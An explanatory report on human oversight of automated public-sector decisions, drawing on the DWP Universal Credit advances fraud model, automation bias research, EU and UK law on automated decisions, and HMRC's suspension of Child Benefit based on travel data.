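# Human oversight of automated public decisions: checking the data, the model and the people who rely on it

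## How an automated public decision is made and where people can check it

Public bodies use software to help decide who receives a benefit, which child-protection referral a social worker looks at first and which claims an investigator opens. An automated decision system is any software that makes or informs an official decision about a person, whether it uses a few fixed rules or machine learning. Usually a frontline official (the reviewer) sees the output and then makes or confirms the decision. Human oversight includes this review, as well as checking, correcting or stopping the system at any stage from data collection onwards.

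The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) concentrates on the moment just before an output takes effect, when an operator can still prevent harm. Many errors enter the case before then, and the operator cannot see some of them. Following a single claim from start to finish makes it easier to identify which errors the operator would miss.

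### One claim, from form to appeal

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age. A new claimant who cannot wait for the first payment can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to check these requests for fraud since May 2022, according to the NAO, the UK's public spending auditor. In 2024/25, DWP provided 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. In *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the public transparency record for the model, DWP estimates that fraud and error accounted for between zero and £60 million of that amount.

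Suppose a warehouse worker loses her job, claims Universal Credit and asks for an advance. She is an invented claimant, but the process is mostly real. She fills in a form about her rent, household, health and last wages. She may misread a question, or the form may have no place to say that her hours changed every week. She is best placed to notice either problem, if the office shows her the answers she gave. The form's designers could notice too, but only from a pattern, such as hundreds of people having trouble with the same question.

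Many systems then compare the claim with records from elsewhere. The Advances Model apparently does not, since DWP lists only live claim data as its input, but Counsel, the magazine of the Bar of England and Wales, mentions separate data-matching systems among DWP's tools. A match can attach another person's record to the claim, or the claimant's own record from the wrong month. If the warehouse reports her final wages late, the tax data will show her as employed after she has left. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019) compared income figures from the tax office with what people had told the benefits agency, and by the EDPS's account a mismatch often led to a debt notice without adequate human oversight. An official who sees only the two figures often cannot explain the difference, though in many cases the claimant or her employer could do so in a minute.

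The next step depends on the kind of software. Some software applies a fixed rule that people wrote down. For example, a rule might flag a claim if recorded earnings exceed declared earnings by more than £100 a month. A flag is the system's signal that a case needs attention or action. Anyone with the text of the rule can trace why it flagged a case, and a lawyer can check whether it misstates the regulations or leaves out people on weekly pay.

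In a trained model, software derives the rule from past cases instead of a person writing it. Each case has a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The Advances Model, which is of this type, uses the characteristics of a claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent, and a request that scores above a threshold counts as high risk. A lawyer would learn very little from reading the model, so analysts have to test it on cases. If officials in past years refused the wrong people, the model may well have learned to pick out similar people.

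A language-model assistant takes instructions in ordinary language and produces text, perhaps a summary of a forty-page case file or a draft refusal letter. It is a form of general-purpose AI, the term the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses for systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. The report describes the performance of such systems as "jagged", meaning strong on some difficult work and faulty on some that looks simple. An assistant may produce no flag or score, and its error may be one missing sentence about a disability. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that much of the oversight of generative AI falls to users, and providers recommend that users check important information. In a benefits office the user is the reviewer, who can be sure the summary is right only by reading the whole case file.

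If the model scores the worker's request for an advance as high risk, the request goes immediately to a DWP employee, who reviews all the available and relevant information before approving or declining the request. The employee does not see the score and is not told that a model made the referral. DWP also mixes in control cases, so that a referral does not by itself show that a request is under suspicion.

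If her score had been below the threshold, she would probably have received the money the same day, without an official looking at her request. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering 2024/25, reports a median wait of zero for requests that no fraud control selected. DWP describes its ultimate safeguard as "always a human intervention and decision", which is true of the requests that the model refers. Most of the fraudulent requests that the model misses go unnoticed, unless another control or a random check catches them.

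Review can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the software. The EDPS describes Robodebt staff who processed debt notices without checking them properly because policy and performance targets rewarded volume. A supervisor could notice this by rereading a sample of decisions. DWP told a parliamentary committee that officials refused around 7,000 high-risk requests for the advances over three years. These refusals directly saved less than £5.0 million.

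After a refusal, the worker can ask for another advance or appeal through the ordinary route; there is no special one for cases that the model referred. An appeal is often her first chance to give an official facts that the system never held. Appeals correct errors in only one direction, because people do not appeal when they receive money they were not entitled to. They also depend on claimants suspecting what went wrong, but claimants may not know that an automated system played any part in their case, and here the official who made the decision may not know either.

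### Why a second look at the same data fails

Suppose the worker's file gives her monthly earnings as £1,400, although she has earned nothing since her job ended. A careful reviewer who reads the file and applies the rules will reach the same answer as the system.

The trouble here is logical, and diligence does not touch it. Two claimants, one who really earns £1,400 and one who does not, look identical on that screen. Whatever method the reviewer uses, identical screens lead to identical decisions, so one of the two claimants gets the wrong one. More time or better training would not help, because the fact that separates them is somewhere else. (An entry that contradicts itself, such as a date of birth in the future, is the exception.)

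The reviewer needs evidence that originated elsewhere to catch the error, such as a bank statement, a call to the employer or the claimant's own account. A second database doesn't help if it copies its figure from the first. The EDPS lists access to the relevant information among the conditions for effective oversight, and DWP's reviewers get "all available and relevant information". How much this protects a claimant depends on whether any of that information comes from outside the claim data.

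### Approving, stepping in, supervising the whole

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies the human's role roughly by what happens if she does nothing. If no decision can be made without her, she is a human in the loop. If the decision goes ahead by default and she can only stop or change it, she is a human on the loop. An influential older scale of automation treats the difference as a small step, placing a machine that acts once the human approves next to one that gives her limited time for a veto. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between the two. For example, an overworked reviewer holds up every payment in the first arrangement but lets every error through in the second.

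The DWP employee is a gate for high-risk requests. An office that sent out refusal letters at five o'clock unless an official pulled one would be using a switch. Under Baum and Laux's definition, a mandatory sign-off is still a gate even when it becomes routine, so readers cannot tell from the label "in the loop" whether anybody is thinking about the decision.

Somebody can also supervise the system's overall performance and decide whether to change it or turn it off. EU ethics guidelines of 2019 called this human-in-command and listed it alongside the in-the-loop and on-the-loop approaches, as AIwire's *EU Promotes 'Human-Centric' AI* (2019) reported. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes it as ultimate authority over the system's objectives. The terms are not settled, and Baum and Laux class a weekly audit as a delayed form of on-the-loop oversight. Whichever term is used, such an audit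 comes too late for decisions that have already taken effect and can only improve later ones.

Some faults are visible only when results are compared across many cases. DWP's fairness assessment found that claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.80 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to have their request referred, but their referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. A reviewer working through one request at a time, without the scores, could not have spotted this. DWP decided to retrain the model.

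Outside bodies can also check the whole process. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, took up concerns that the model discriminated by nationality. Its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that the IMA visited DWP, saw confidential data and closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action. Part of its assurance was that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. The model could still treat nationalities unequally, because other characteristics of a claim can correlate with nationality, and DWP found that non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be referred. Their referrals were about as likely to be correct as those of UK nationals.

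Most offices need more than one of these positions. In a checklist on human intervention, EDPS (2026) asks for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere. EU law adds further duties.

### The four outcomes of a flag

A system can be right or wrong both when it flags a request and when it does not. The table illustrates this with invented figures, in which 200 of 10,000 requests for an advance are fraudulent and the system flags 500.

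| | Fraudulent request | Legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| System flags it | True positive: 120 | False positive: 380 |
| System does not flag it | False negative: 80 | True negative: 9,420 |

Three measures come out of these four numbers.

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correctly flagged:
true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives) = 120 ÷ 500 = 24%.

Sensitivity is the share of fraudulent requests that the system flags: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives) = 120 ÷ 200 = 60%.

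Specificity is the share of legitimate requests that the system does not flag: true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives) = 9,420 ÷ 9,800 ≈ 96%.

A reviewer who trusts the flags here will be wrong three times out of four, even though the specificity is 96%. Legitimate requests outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging just 4% of them produces more flags than there are fraudulent requests.

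DWP calls precision the "true discovery rate" and counts a referral as correct when the human decision maker refused payment. This matters a great deal for oversight because wrongful refusals also count as correct referrals. In the illustration, suppose that reviewers rightly refuse all 120 fraudulent requests in the flagged pile and wrongly refuse 50 of the legitimate ones. Measured precision rises from 24% to 34% even though the model has not improved.

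DWP also reports that the model is 2.9 times more effective at identifying fraudulent advances than a random sample, which includes requests that the model scored as low risk. That ratio does not give the model's precision, which would be about 3% if 1% of the sample were fraudulent and about 29% if 10% were.

### Reliance and its errors

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over contrary information. Suppose a reviewer has the warehouse's letter confirming that the job ended, but the system lists the worker as still employed. The reviewer shows automation bias if they accept the system's entry only because it came from the system.

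Over-reliance means accepting the output when it is wrong, whatever the motive. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used a profiling algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories. Advisers had the authority to override its output, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. An adviser who accepted a category she knew was wrong was over-relying on the system, but not because of automation bias, so training her to be more sceptical would not have helped.

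Under-reliance, the opposite mistake, is rejecting the output when it is right. For example, after a month of false alarms, an official might dismiss a flag for a duplicate claim without opening it, even though the claim is a duplicate.

Researchers also sort errors by what the official did. A commission error is acting on wrong output, as when an official stops a pension because the system has matched the pensioner to the death record of someone with the same name. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a social worker closes an unflagged child-protection referral without a visit, although the notes mention an unexplained injury. In the table's terms, commission errors start from false positives and omission errors from false negatives. But a false negative leads to an omission error only if an official could have noticed the problem. When low-risk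 requests go straight to payment, no official reviews them, so a missed problem is a result of the system's design.

Frequent agreement with a system does not by itself establish any of this. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. The EDPS calls it a classic case of automation bias, partly because officers frequently followed the tool's recommendation. But officers should often agree with a tool that is often right, so what they did when it was wrong is better evidence of bias.

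### From cockpits to public offices

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied industrial process control, described how engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote, in a passage that the EDPS quotes.

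Automation bias got its name from aviation research in the 1990s. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut off an engine did so, although they insisted in an interview that they would only reduce the power to idle. Acting on a false alert is called a commission error. A 2005 simulation with experienced air-traffic controllers produced omission errors, in which people miss a problem that the automation fails to flag. When the device that warned of conflicts between aircraft failed, considerably fewer controllers detected the conflict than when they worked manually.

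*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces the human in the loop to aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the model. A benefits reviewer has all three roles. She is meant to protect the claimant, her approval releases the money, and her refusals can become training labels, because DWP trains the Advances Model on the outcomes of past advances.

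The comparison with pilots is weakest on feedback, because an official who refuses an honest claimant may never learn of the mistake, while a pilot who shuts off a working engine usually finds out before the flight ends. Unless the claimant appeals, the refusal can stay in the data as a correct prediction of fraud.

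## Deciding what human oversight has to achieve

A law may require a human to make or confirm a decision, but an official can review every case for a year without anybody learning whether she corrects the system's mistakes. To find out, an agency needs an aim that a test could show it has missed, such as "reviewers catch at least 95% of wrong flags" rather than "reviewers consider each flag carefully". It also has to decide what counts as a wrong flag and who judges it.

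To turn the duty into an aim, the agency names the harm it wants to prevent, such as an honest claimant losing her money, and finds the stage at which somebody could prevent it. It then picks a number it can use to check whether they do. The aim should concern the data if the harm comes from a false earnings figure, and the model or the reviewer if it comes from a wrong flag on correct data. Laws on automated decisions differ considerably in which of these stages they cover, and almost all let the agency choose the numbers.

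### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists some systems that govern access to essential public services among them. Annex III, which sets out the high-risk uses, includes software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or to reduce or reclaim them. The Act generally excludes software that only executes rules written by people. It therefore covers a trained benefits model, but probably not a rule that flags every earnings gap above £100.

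The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. An agency that builds its own model is both. Four articles matter most for oversight:

- Article 10 covers data. The sets used for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and the provider has to examine them for bias.
- Article 14 covers human oversight. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it.
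- Article 15 covers accuracy. The provider must reach an "appropriate" level and declare it, with the measures used, in the instructions.
- Article 26 covers the deployer, which must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system in use and check that any input data under its control suit the purpose.

Together, these articles cover the process from the training data to the decision, but they don't require the same kind of evidence at each stage. The provider has to state a figure for the model's accuracy, but nobody has to state one for the reviewers' accuracy. Article 27 comes closest to requiring this, since public bodies must assess the effect on people's rights before first use and describe their oversight measures. But a description of who reviews what would seem to be enough, even if the reviewers miss every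 error.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. A system already in service by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly, except that high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits model that went live this year could therefore run unchanged for almost four years before Article 14 applied to it. An agency should not count on more time, because the dates are fixed. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that they do not depend on the publication of technical standards, even though late standards were one reason for the delay.

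The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14, 15 and 26, but it did change who may use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. Providers of high-risk systems could already do this, and a new Article 4a allows deployers to do it too, without waiting for December 2027, but does not require them to. An agency may use sensitive data only if the check is impossible with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, and it must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

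The European Union also softened the general duty to train staff. Organisations must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that a stricter duty still applies to high-risk systems, which must be overseen by people with the necessary competence. A training certificate is evidence of that competence, but it is weak evidence that the holder notices when the system flags a case wrongly.

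### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies, and it covers systems that follow fixed rules as well as trained models. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions for consent, for contracts and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public bodies will usually need the last exception.

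European data protection authorities have said that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, so having an official just click "approve" would not stop a decision from being "solely" automated. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made the rule harder to avoid in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

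SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, so applying the judgment to one agency's model and its own reviewers takes a further step, but the reasoning carries over fairly naturally. If officials nearly always do what a risk score suggests, the agency will struggle to argue that the score doesn't determine the outcome. It would need to know how much its reviewers' decisions depend on the score, and few agencies could work that out from their ordinary records. Even then it would have shown only that a human took part, because a reviewer who thinks independently but gets most cases wrong would still satisfy Article 22.

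### The UK, Canada and the United States

| Rule | Stages it reaches | Proof that review works |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Data, model, decision, monitoring | Accuracy figures for the system, none for reviewers |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Decision, later challenge | None, but a token reviewer does not count |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Decision, later challenge | None, but human involvement must be "meaningful" |
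| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Data, testing, decision, monitoring, later challenge | Tests of the system, no pass mark for reviewers |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Data, testing, decision, monitoring, appeal | Tests of the system, no pass mark for reviewers |

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, but the Act sets no measure of "meaningful". It permits most solely automated decisions, provided that people are told about the decision and can make their case, contest the outcome and get a human to intervene. The limits are tighter for decisions based on sensitive data.

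Older British law requires more of the official. When Parliament gives a power to a minister, the minister or the department's staff must exercise it themselves and consider the case. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, conclude that uncritical reliance on an algorithm "probably" breaches the rules against fettering a discretion (binding oneself in advance) or delegating it. This is their reading of general principles, and they found that automation bias had not been a major legal concern in any of the six other countries they examined. Courts also enforce these rules only after a decision has been made, when a claimant with enough knowledge and money brings a case.

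Canada's directive binds federal departments and sorts systems into four impact levels. At the two highest, a human must make the final decision. Departments must also test for bias before launch, check data quality and monitor results. The US memorandum, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, calls for federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI, assess its impact, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a route of appeal. It does not bind the states and counties that run much of American welfare and child protection.

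### Ben Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines the role that 41 laws, guidance papers and other documents give to the human. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions. Another 14 emphasize the official's discretion, including ten about American risk tools for criminal justice and child protection. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. None of these defines the word precisely, but they suggest that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information herself.

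Green objects that people mostly cannot do this. In the studies he reviews, people reject accurate advice and follow inaccurate advice, explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong outputs, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify. The last finding matters for Article 14 because a reviewer can be aware of over-reliance and still over-rely. But Green also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-protection staff overrode many of a tool's errors. An agency therefore cannot infer from the research that its own reviewers will fail, though it has even less reason to assume that they will succeed.

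He also objects that the reviewer's presence makes a poor system look safe and shifts the blame from the leaders who bought it to the official who used it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man on a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the technology was wrong 96% of the time.

Green sees the same false reassurance in *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a reoffending score at sentencing so long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is worth using only if it can change a sentence, in which case its quality matters, and relying on the judge's discretion does not improve that quality.

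Green thinks this objection would hold even if reviewers were good at their job, because effective review would make it harder to ask whether the agency should have the system at all. He is surely right about a tool whose purpose is unjust, since catching its errors doesn't change that purpose. The objection is weaker for an ordinary check on benefit payments, because the public's sense of security is no longer false once an agency has shown that its reviewers correct most wrong flags.

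He would require an agency to justify an algorithm in a written report before adopting it. The agency would first consider whether the use crosses a "red line", as he believes police facial recognition does, and then how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far tests support the algorithm. Humans should decide alone where a decision needs much judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy. If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, software should do most of the work, and too much human involvement could make decisions worse. In the mixed cases, humans decide by default and use the algorithm only if research shows that it helps them.

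Any planned human review would also need evidence that it works. Green suggests running laboratory experiments, first with laypeople because this is quick and cheap, then with the practitioners who would use the tool, and monitoring the results after launch. None of the policies he surveyed required testing people and the algorithm together.

The agency would then submit the report to the public or an elected body, and could not use the system without approval. For cities, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's consent for surveillance technology after a public discussion. State and federal agencies could publish their plans for comment, as they do for new regulations.

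Green asks for experimental evidence that reviewers catch errors but offers none that councillors or public comments stop bad systems, and he concedes that robust public participation remains an open challenge. Approval may still be right on democratic grounds, since a community can reasonably want a say in how officials judge its members. But as a safeguard against error, approval is about as untested as human review. The written justification does not depend on approval, and an agency could produce one now without any new law.

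### Discretion and the chance to contest

A defender of human review can answer that it has purposes besides catching errors. Benefit rules contain words such as "reasonable" and "hardship", and no model can weigh a circumstance that nobody recorded. A person who has lost her income also needs somebody who can listen to her and change the decision. Green accepts much of this and does not propose removing human reviewers. In British law, the official's judgement is part of what makes the decision lawful, however accurate the software is.

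In their checklist for public bodies, Zerilli and colleagues recommend barring officials from interfering with a system's output where the machine clearly performs better, since interference can make results worse. That is sensible for adding up twelve months of earnings. But if the ban covered the whole decision, it would produce the fettering they warn about, so the agency has to split the task and work out which part the law gives to a person.

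An agency can test whether its officials exercise discretion by sampling overrides, recording the reason for each, and asking experienced colleagues to decide the same cases without seeing the system's output or the first official's decision. Officials are using discretion as intended when their overrides rest on facts the system lacked and their colleagues reach the same decisions. If most overrides only reweigh facts the model already used, the officials are substituting their own predictions for the model's, and the studies Green cites suggest that such predictions are usually worse.

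The chance to contest a decision should be judged by the share of all mistakes it corrects. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 40 people, ten of them ask for a human review, and the reviewer corrects eight of the refusals. The agency can truthfully report that 80% of these appeals succeeded, although review corrected only 20% of the mistakes. Green objects that a right to human intervention leaves the work of contesting a decision to people it has already harmed. The reply is therefore a good reason to keep a reviewer whom claimants can reach, but not to accept a less accurate system because she is there.

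### What the European Data Protection Supervisor asks for

The 2025 paper by the EDPS offers no legal interpretation, but it is more definite than the laws about what "effective" means. Oversight is effective if it has a tangible positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. Borrowing from work by Sterz and colleagues, it sets four necessary conditions:

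- the system gives the reviewer a means to intervene and override it;
- she has the information she needs to understand and evaluate its decisions;
- she has the agency to override it when appropriate, without fear of the consequences;
- she has "fitting intentions", meaning that she sets out to reduce risk and takes the affected people's interests into account.

Most of these depend on the reviewer's employer. A daily quota of refusals may change a well-meaning reviewer's intentions over the course of a day. The EDPS therefore asks organisations to give reviewers enough time per case, decent working conditions and training that includes real examples of the system's failures. Reviewers should also know which error to watch for most closely. When something goes wrong, the organisation should look for causes in the alerts, procedures and workload before it blames the reviewer.

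The paper also suggests ways to check the oversight itself. Outside auditors should examine how far reviewers depend on the system's output. An agency that cannot review every decision should review a sample, taking more from high-risk or uncertain cases. A second official can check important decisions, either after the first or independently at the same time. Simulated anomalies can keep reviewers alert, and feedback from affected people can expose problems that staff and auditors miss. The EDPS also cites the legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal to build distrust into the oversight by rotating the people in supervisory roles and publishing the results of tests on human oversight.

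These requirements specify the conditions for review well. They are necessary, but nobody has shown that they are sufficient, and an agency could meet them all and still have reviewers who miss half the wrong flags. The EDPS recognises this gap and calls for standard measures of how well oversight detects and corrects errors. Much like Green, it also wants public evaluation and approval before deployment. It doesn't set a minimum level of performance, so for now each agency has to set its own.

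### From Article 14 to a number and a name

Under one part of Article 14, a reviewer must be able to disregard or reverse a wrong output. The following example illustrates this with invented figures. The system described earlier flags 500 of 10,000 requests for an advance. Of those flags, 120 are right and 380 are wrong.

The agency's leaders begin with the harm and decide that they will tolerate at most 20 wrongful refusals per 10,000 requests. Reviewers must then clear at least 360 of the 380 wrong flags:

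360 ÷ 380 ≈ 94.7%, which the agency rounds up to 95%.

A reviewer could reach 95% by approving everything, so the agency also asks reviewers to refuse at least 80% of the fraudulent requests in the pile, or 96 of the 120. If they exactly meet both aims, they will refuse 115 people, 96 of them rightly and 19 wrongly. If they still refuse 96 fraudulent requests but clear only 70% of the wrong flags, they will refuse 114 honest claimants, more than the number of fraudsters they stop.

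The 95% target depends on how many wrong flags the model produces. If retraining cut them to 200, reviewers would need to clear only 90% of them to stay within the limit of 20. The agency should recalculate the target whenever the model changes and consider whether improving the model would be easier than requiring reviewers to be nearly perfect.

| Aim | Evidence | If the agency misses it |
|---|---|---|
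| Reviewers clear at least 95% of wrong flags | Planted cases: files with known answers, mixed into ordinary work | A second official checks every refusal |
| Reviewers refuse at least 80% of fraudulent flagged requests | Planted cases of fraud | The agency reviews guidance and the information on file |
| Every refusal rests on some evidence from outside the claim data | A monthly random check of refused files | The official reopens the case and obtains the evidence |
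| No reviewer suffers for a justified override | Override records, performance targets, an anonymous staff survey | Managers change the targets |

The agency also has to decide in advance how much evidence is enough. If reviewers clear 95 of 100 planted wrong flags, their true rate could plausibly be between about 89% and 98%, so a score that just meets the required rate is weak evidence that the reviewers meet it in general.

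Finally, someone must be responsible for the result. Article 26 requires the agency to appoint overseers with authority, but does not specify who is responsible if they keep missing errors. The agency names the director of the benefit, who, unlike a reviewer, controls both the model and the workload. She can hire staff, change targets and switch the model off. The director signs the aims before launch and publishes the results each quarter. If reviewers clear only 70% of the planted wrong flags, she suspends refusals of flagged requests until a second official is in place to check them.

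## Checking how the data are gathered

In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax department, suspended Child Benefit for 23,794 claimants because airline records suggested that they had left the country. HMRC gave its reviewers very little outside evidence for catching false records. By July 2026, according to a letter from its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), HMRC had confirmed that about 14,400 of the claimants were entitled to the money.

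HMRC told the public spending auditors that its staff, and not software, opened the enquiries and stopped the payments. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) traces much of the harm to earlier choices about which data to use, what to check them against and who could change the process. An agency can catch mistakes like these by taking every data source through five steps before it relies on it:

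1. Write down the event that the source records and the fact that the decision needs, and list what could make one true and the other false.
2. Find out which people and events the source leaves out.
3. Check a sample of the matches by hand.
4. Choose a check that rests on evidence from elsewhere, and run it before anybody loses money.
5. Have a named senior official approve every later change, including changes to data that another body supplies.

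### From a booking to a country of residence

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families in the UK. After the first claim, HMRC may have no further contact with a family until the child turns 16, so a parent who moves abroad without telling anyone can keep receiving the money for years. In 2021 HMRC saw that the Home Office, which runs the UK's borders, held travel data that might reveal such moves. The law allowing the two departments to share data required a pilot first, so in 2024 HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office sent back the details of those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

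Each record came from an airline passing on a passenger's details before a flight. HMRC needed to know whether the claimant still lived in the UK. To conclude from the record that she did not, HMRC had to assume that she boarded, that a missing return flight meant she stayed away, and that 12 weeks away meant she lived elsewhere. It also had to assume that living elsewhere ended her entitlement, which is not always true. For example, Crown servants posted abroad keep the benefit, as do some people who moved to Europe under the Brexit Withdrawal Agreement.

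Passengers do not always board their flights. Someone who never leaves has no return flight, so this data does not distinguish a cancelled holiday from emigration. *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, from the Belfast news site The Detail, describes a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The same site's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands* describes a woman who missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis.

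The Home Office had told HMRC about this weakness, advising that the data could not establish where a person lived and were only a starting point for enquiries. No better source was available, because the UK does not collect border-control data on departures, and its records of arrivals are not on the systems the Home Office uses to share data.

The remaining source was the claimant, who knows whether she travelled. The 2025 letters asked for four kinds of evidence, including tickets for the return journey, which a family that had stayed at home could not supply. Advice groups later suggested that HMRC simply ask people whether they had travelled. One of the new forms has a declaration for those who did not travel as planned.

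### Missing journeys home

British and Irish citizens can move freely between the two countries. A family from Belfast can fly to Italy from a local airport, come home through Dublin and drive across the border, and the Home Office will have no record of the return. HMRC used only flight data at first, so it also had no record of the return if a family flew to France and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel.

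The effect in Northern Ireland was severe. Marks reports that HMRC opened enquiries on 826 claimants there and found 744 of them (90%) eligible. His figures imply that about 60% of those investigated in the rest of the UK were eligible.

Members of Parliament asked why the pilot had not revealed this. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Jonathan Athow, a director general at HMRC, said that the pilot had probably looked at only 140 cases from Northern Ireland, which might have been too few. That is hard to accept. If 90% of those 140 had been eligible, there would have been 126 of them, where the pilot's overall rate would lead one to expect about 64. Nobody needs a statistician to notice a gap of that size, but somebody does have to split the results by region. (The pilot covered a shorter period than the rollout, so the true gap may have been smaller.)

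An agency can also ask people who know how claimants live. Advice NI, an advice charity that HMRC funds, told The Detail that HMRC had not consulted it about the pilot or the rollout, and that it would have warned of the risk to claimants in Northern Ireland. HMRC had also decided against consulting parents, reasoning that its privacy notices were sufficient, although a parent in Belfast could have explained the problem with Dublin airport.

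Travel data can miss emigrants too, such as a family that leaves for good by ferry. The pilot could not show how often this happened, because HMRC followed up only the claimants whose names the Home Office returned. To estimate it, HMRC would have had to investigate a random sample of the other claimants.

### Testing the match

HMRC supplied each claimant's name, National Insurance number, date of birth and address, and the Home Office looked for the same person in its travel data. The National Audit Office found that the 2025 cases included incorrect travel records and records attached to the wrong person, but it did not assess the quality of the Home Office data as a whole. The Detail quotes the official borders inspectorate, which had called Home Office data "often incomplete, inconsistent, or simply wrong".

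When software fails to link two records about one person, the agency usually learns less about her. A missed link is more dangerous in the travel match. If the software finds her outbound flight but not her flight home, perhaps because an airline misspelt her name, she seems to have emigrated. A test therefore has to look for missed links as well as false ones.

To estimate how often the match makes false links, staff can draw 200 matches at random and check other documents to see whether each flight belonged to the claimant. Even if they find no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. To estimate how often it misses links, the agency needs people who are known to have gone abroad and returned. HMRC could have asked a few hundred of its own employees for permission to run the match on their last holidays, then counted how many the match wrongly showed as living abroad.

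The dates in the data need a separate check. The pilot searched for absences in the previous 12 months, but the data for the 2025 rollout went back five years. HMRC told the auditors that it had not planned this and discovered it only after the rollout had begun. Nothing looked wrong, because the data-sharing agreement allowed the longer period and the share of claimants who matched was about the same as before. (One would expect a longer search to return more matches, and the auditors do not explain why it didn't.) Sorting the file by date would have revealed the change.

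The longer period also produced cases that made no sense. HMRC opened enquiries about children who had not been born at the time of the supposed absence, and The Detail found letters to parents about holidays taken up to three years earlier. A computer can screen out such cases before an official sees them by rejecting any trip outside the agreed period and any absence that ended before the child's birth.

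### The employment check

HMRC did have payroll records that could show an airline's data were wrong. Under Pay As You Earn (PAYE), British employers deduct tax from wages and report both to HMRC. If an employer kept paying a claimant during or after her supposed absence, she probably still lived in the UK. In the pilot, experienced staff looked for such payments before opening an enquiry and dropped the case if they found them.

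The following example applies the pilot's rates to an invented total of 10,000 matches. Precision here is the share of suspended families who were ineligible.

| | No employment check | Employment check first |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible families removed before suspension | 0 | 1,200 |
| Ineligible families suspended | 5,400 | 5,400 |
| Eligible families suspended | 4,600 | 3,400 |
| Precision | 5,400 ÷ 10,000 = 54% | 5,400 ÷ 8,800 ≈ 61% |

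The check spares about a quarter of the eligible families, assuming that everyone it removes is eligible. But it would also spare an emigrant who kept a British job.

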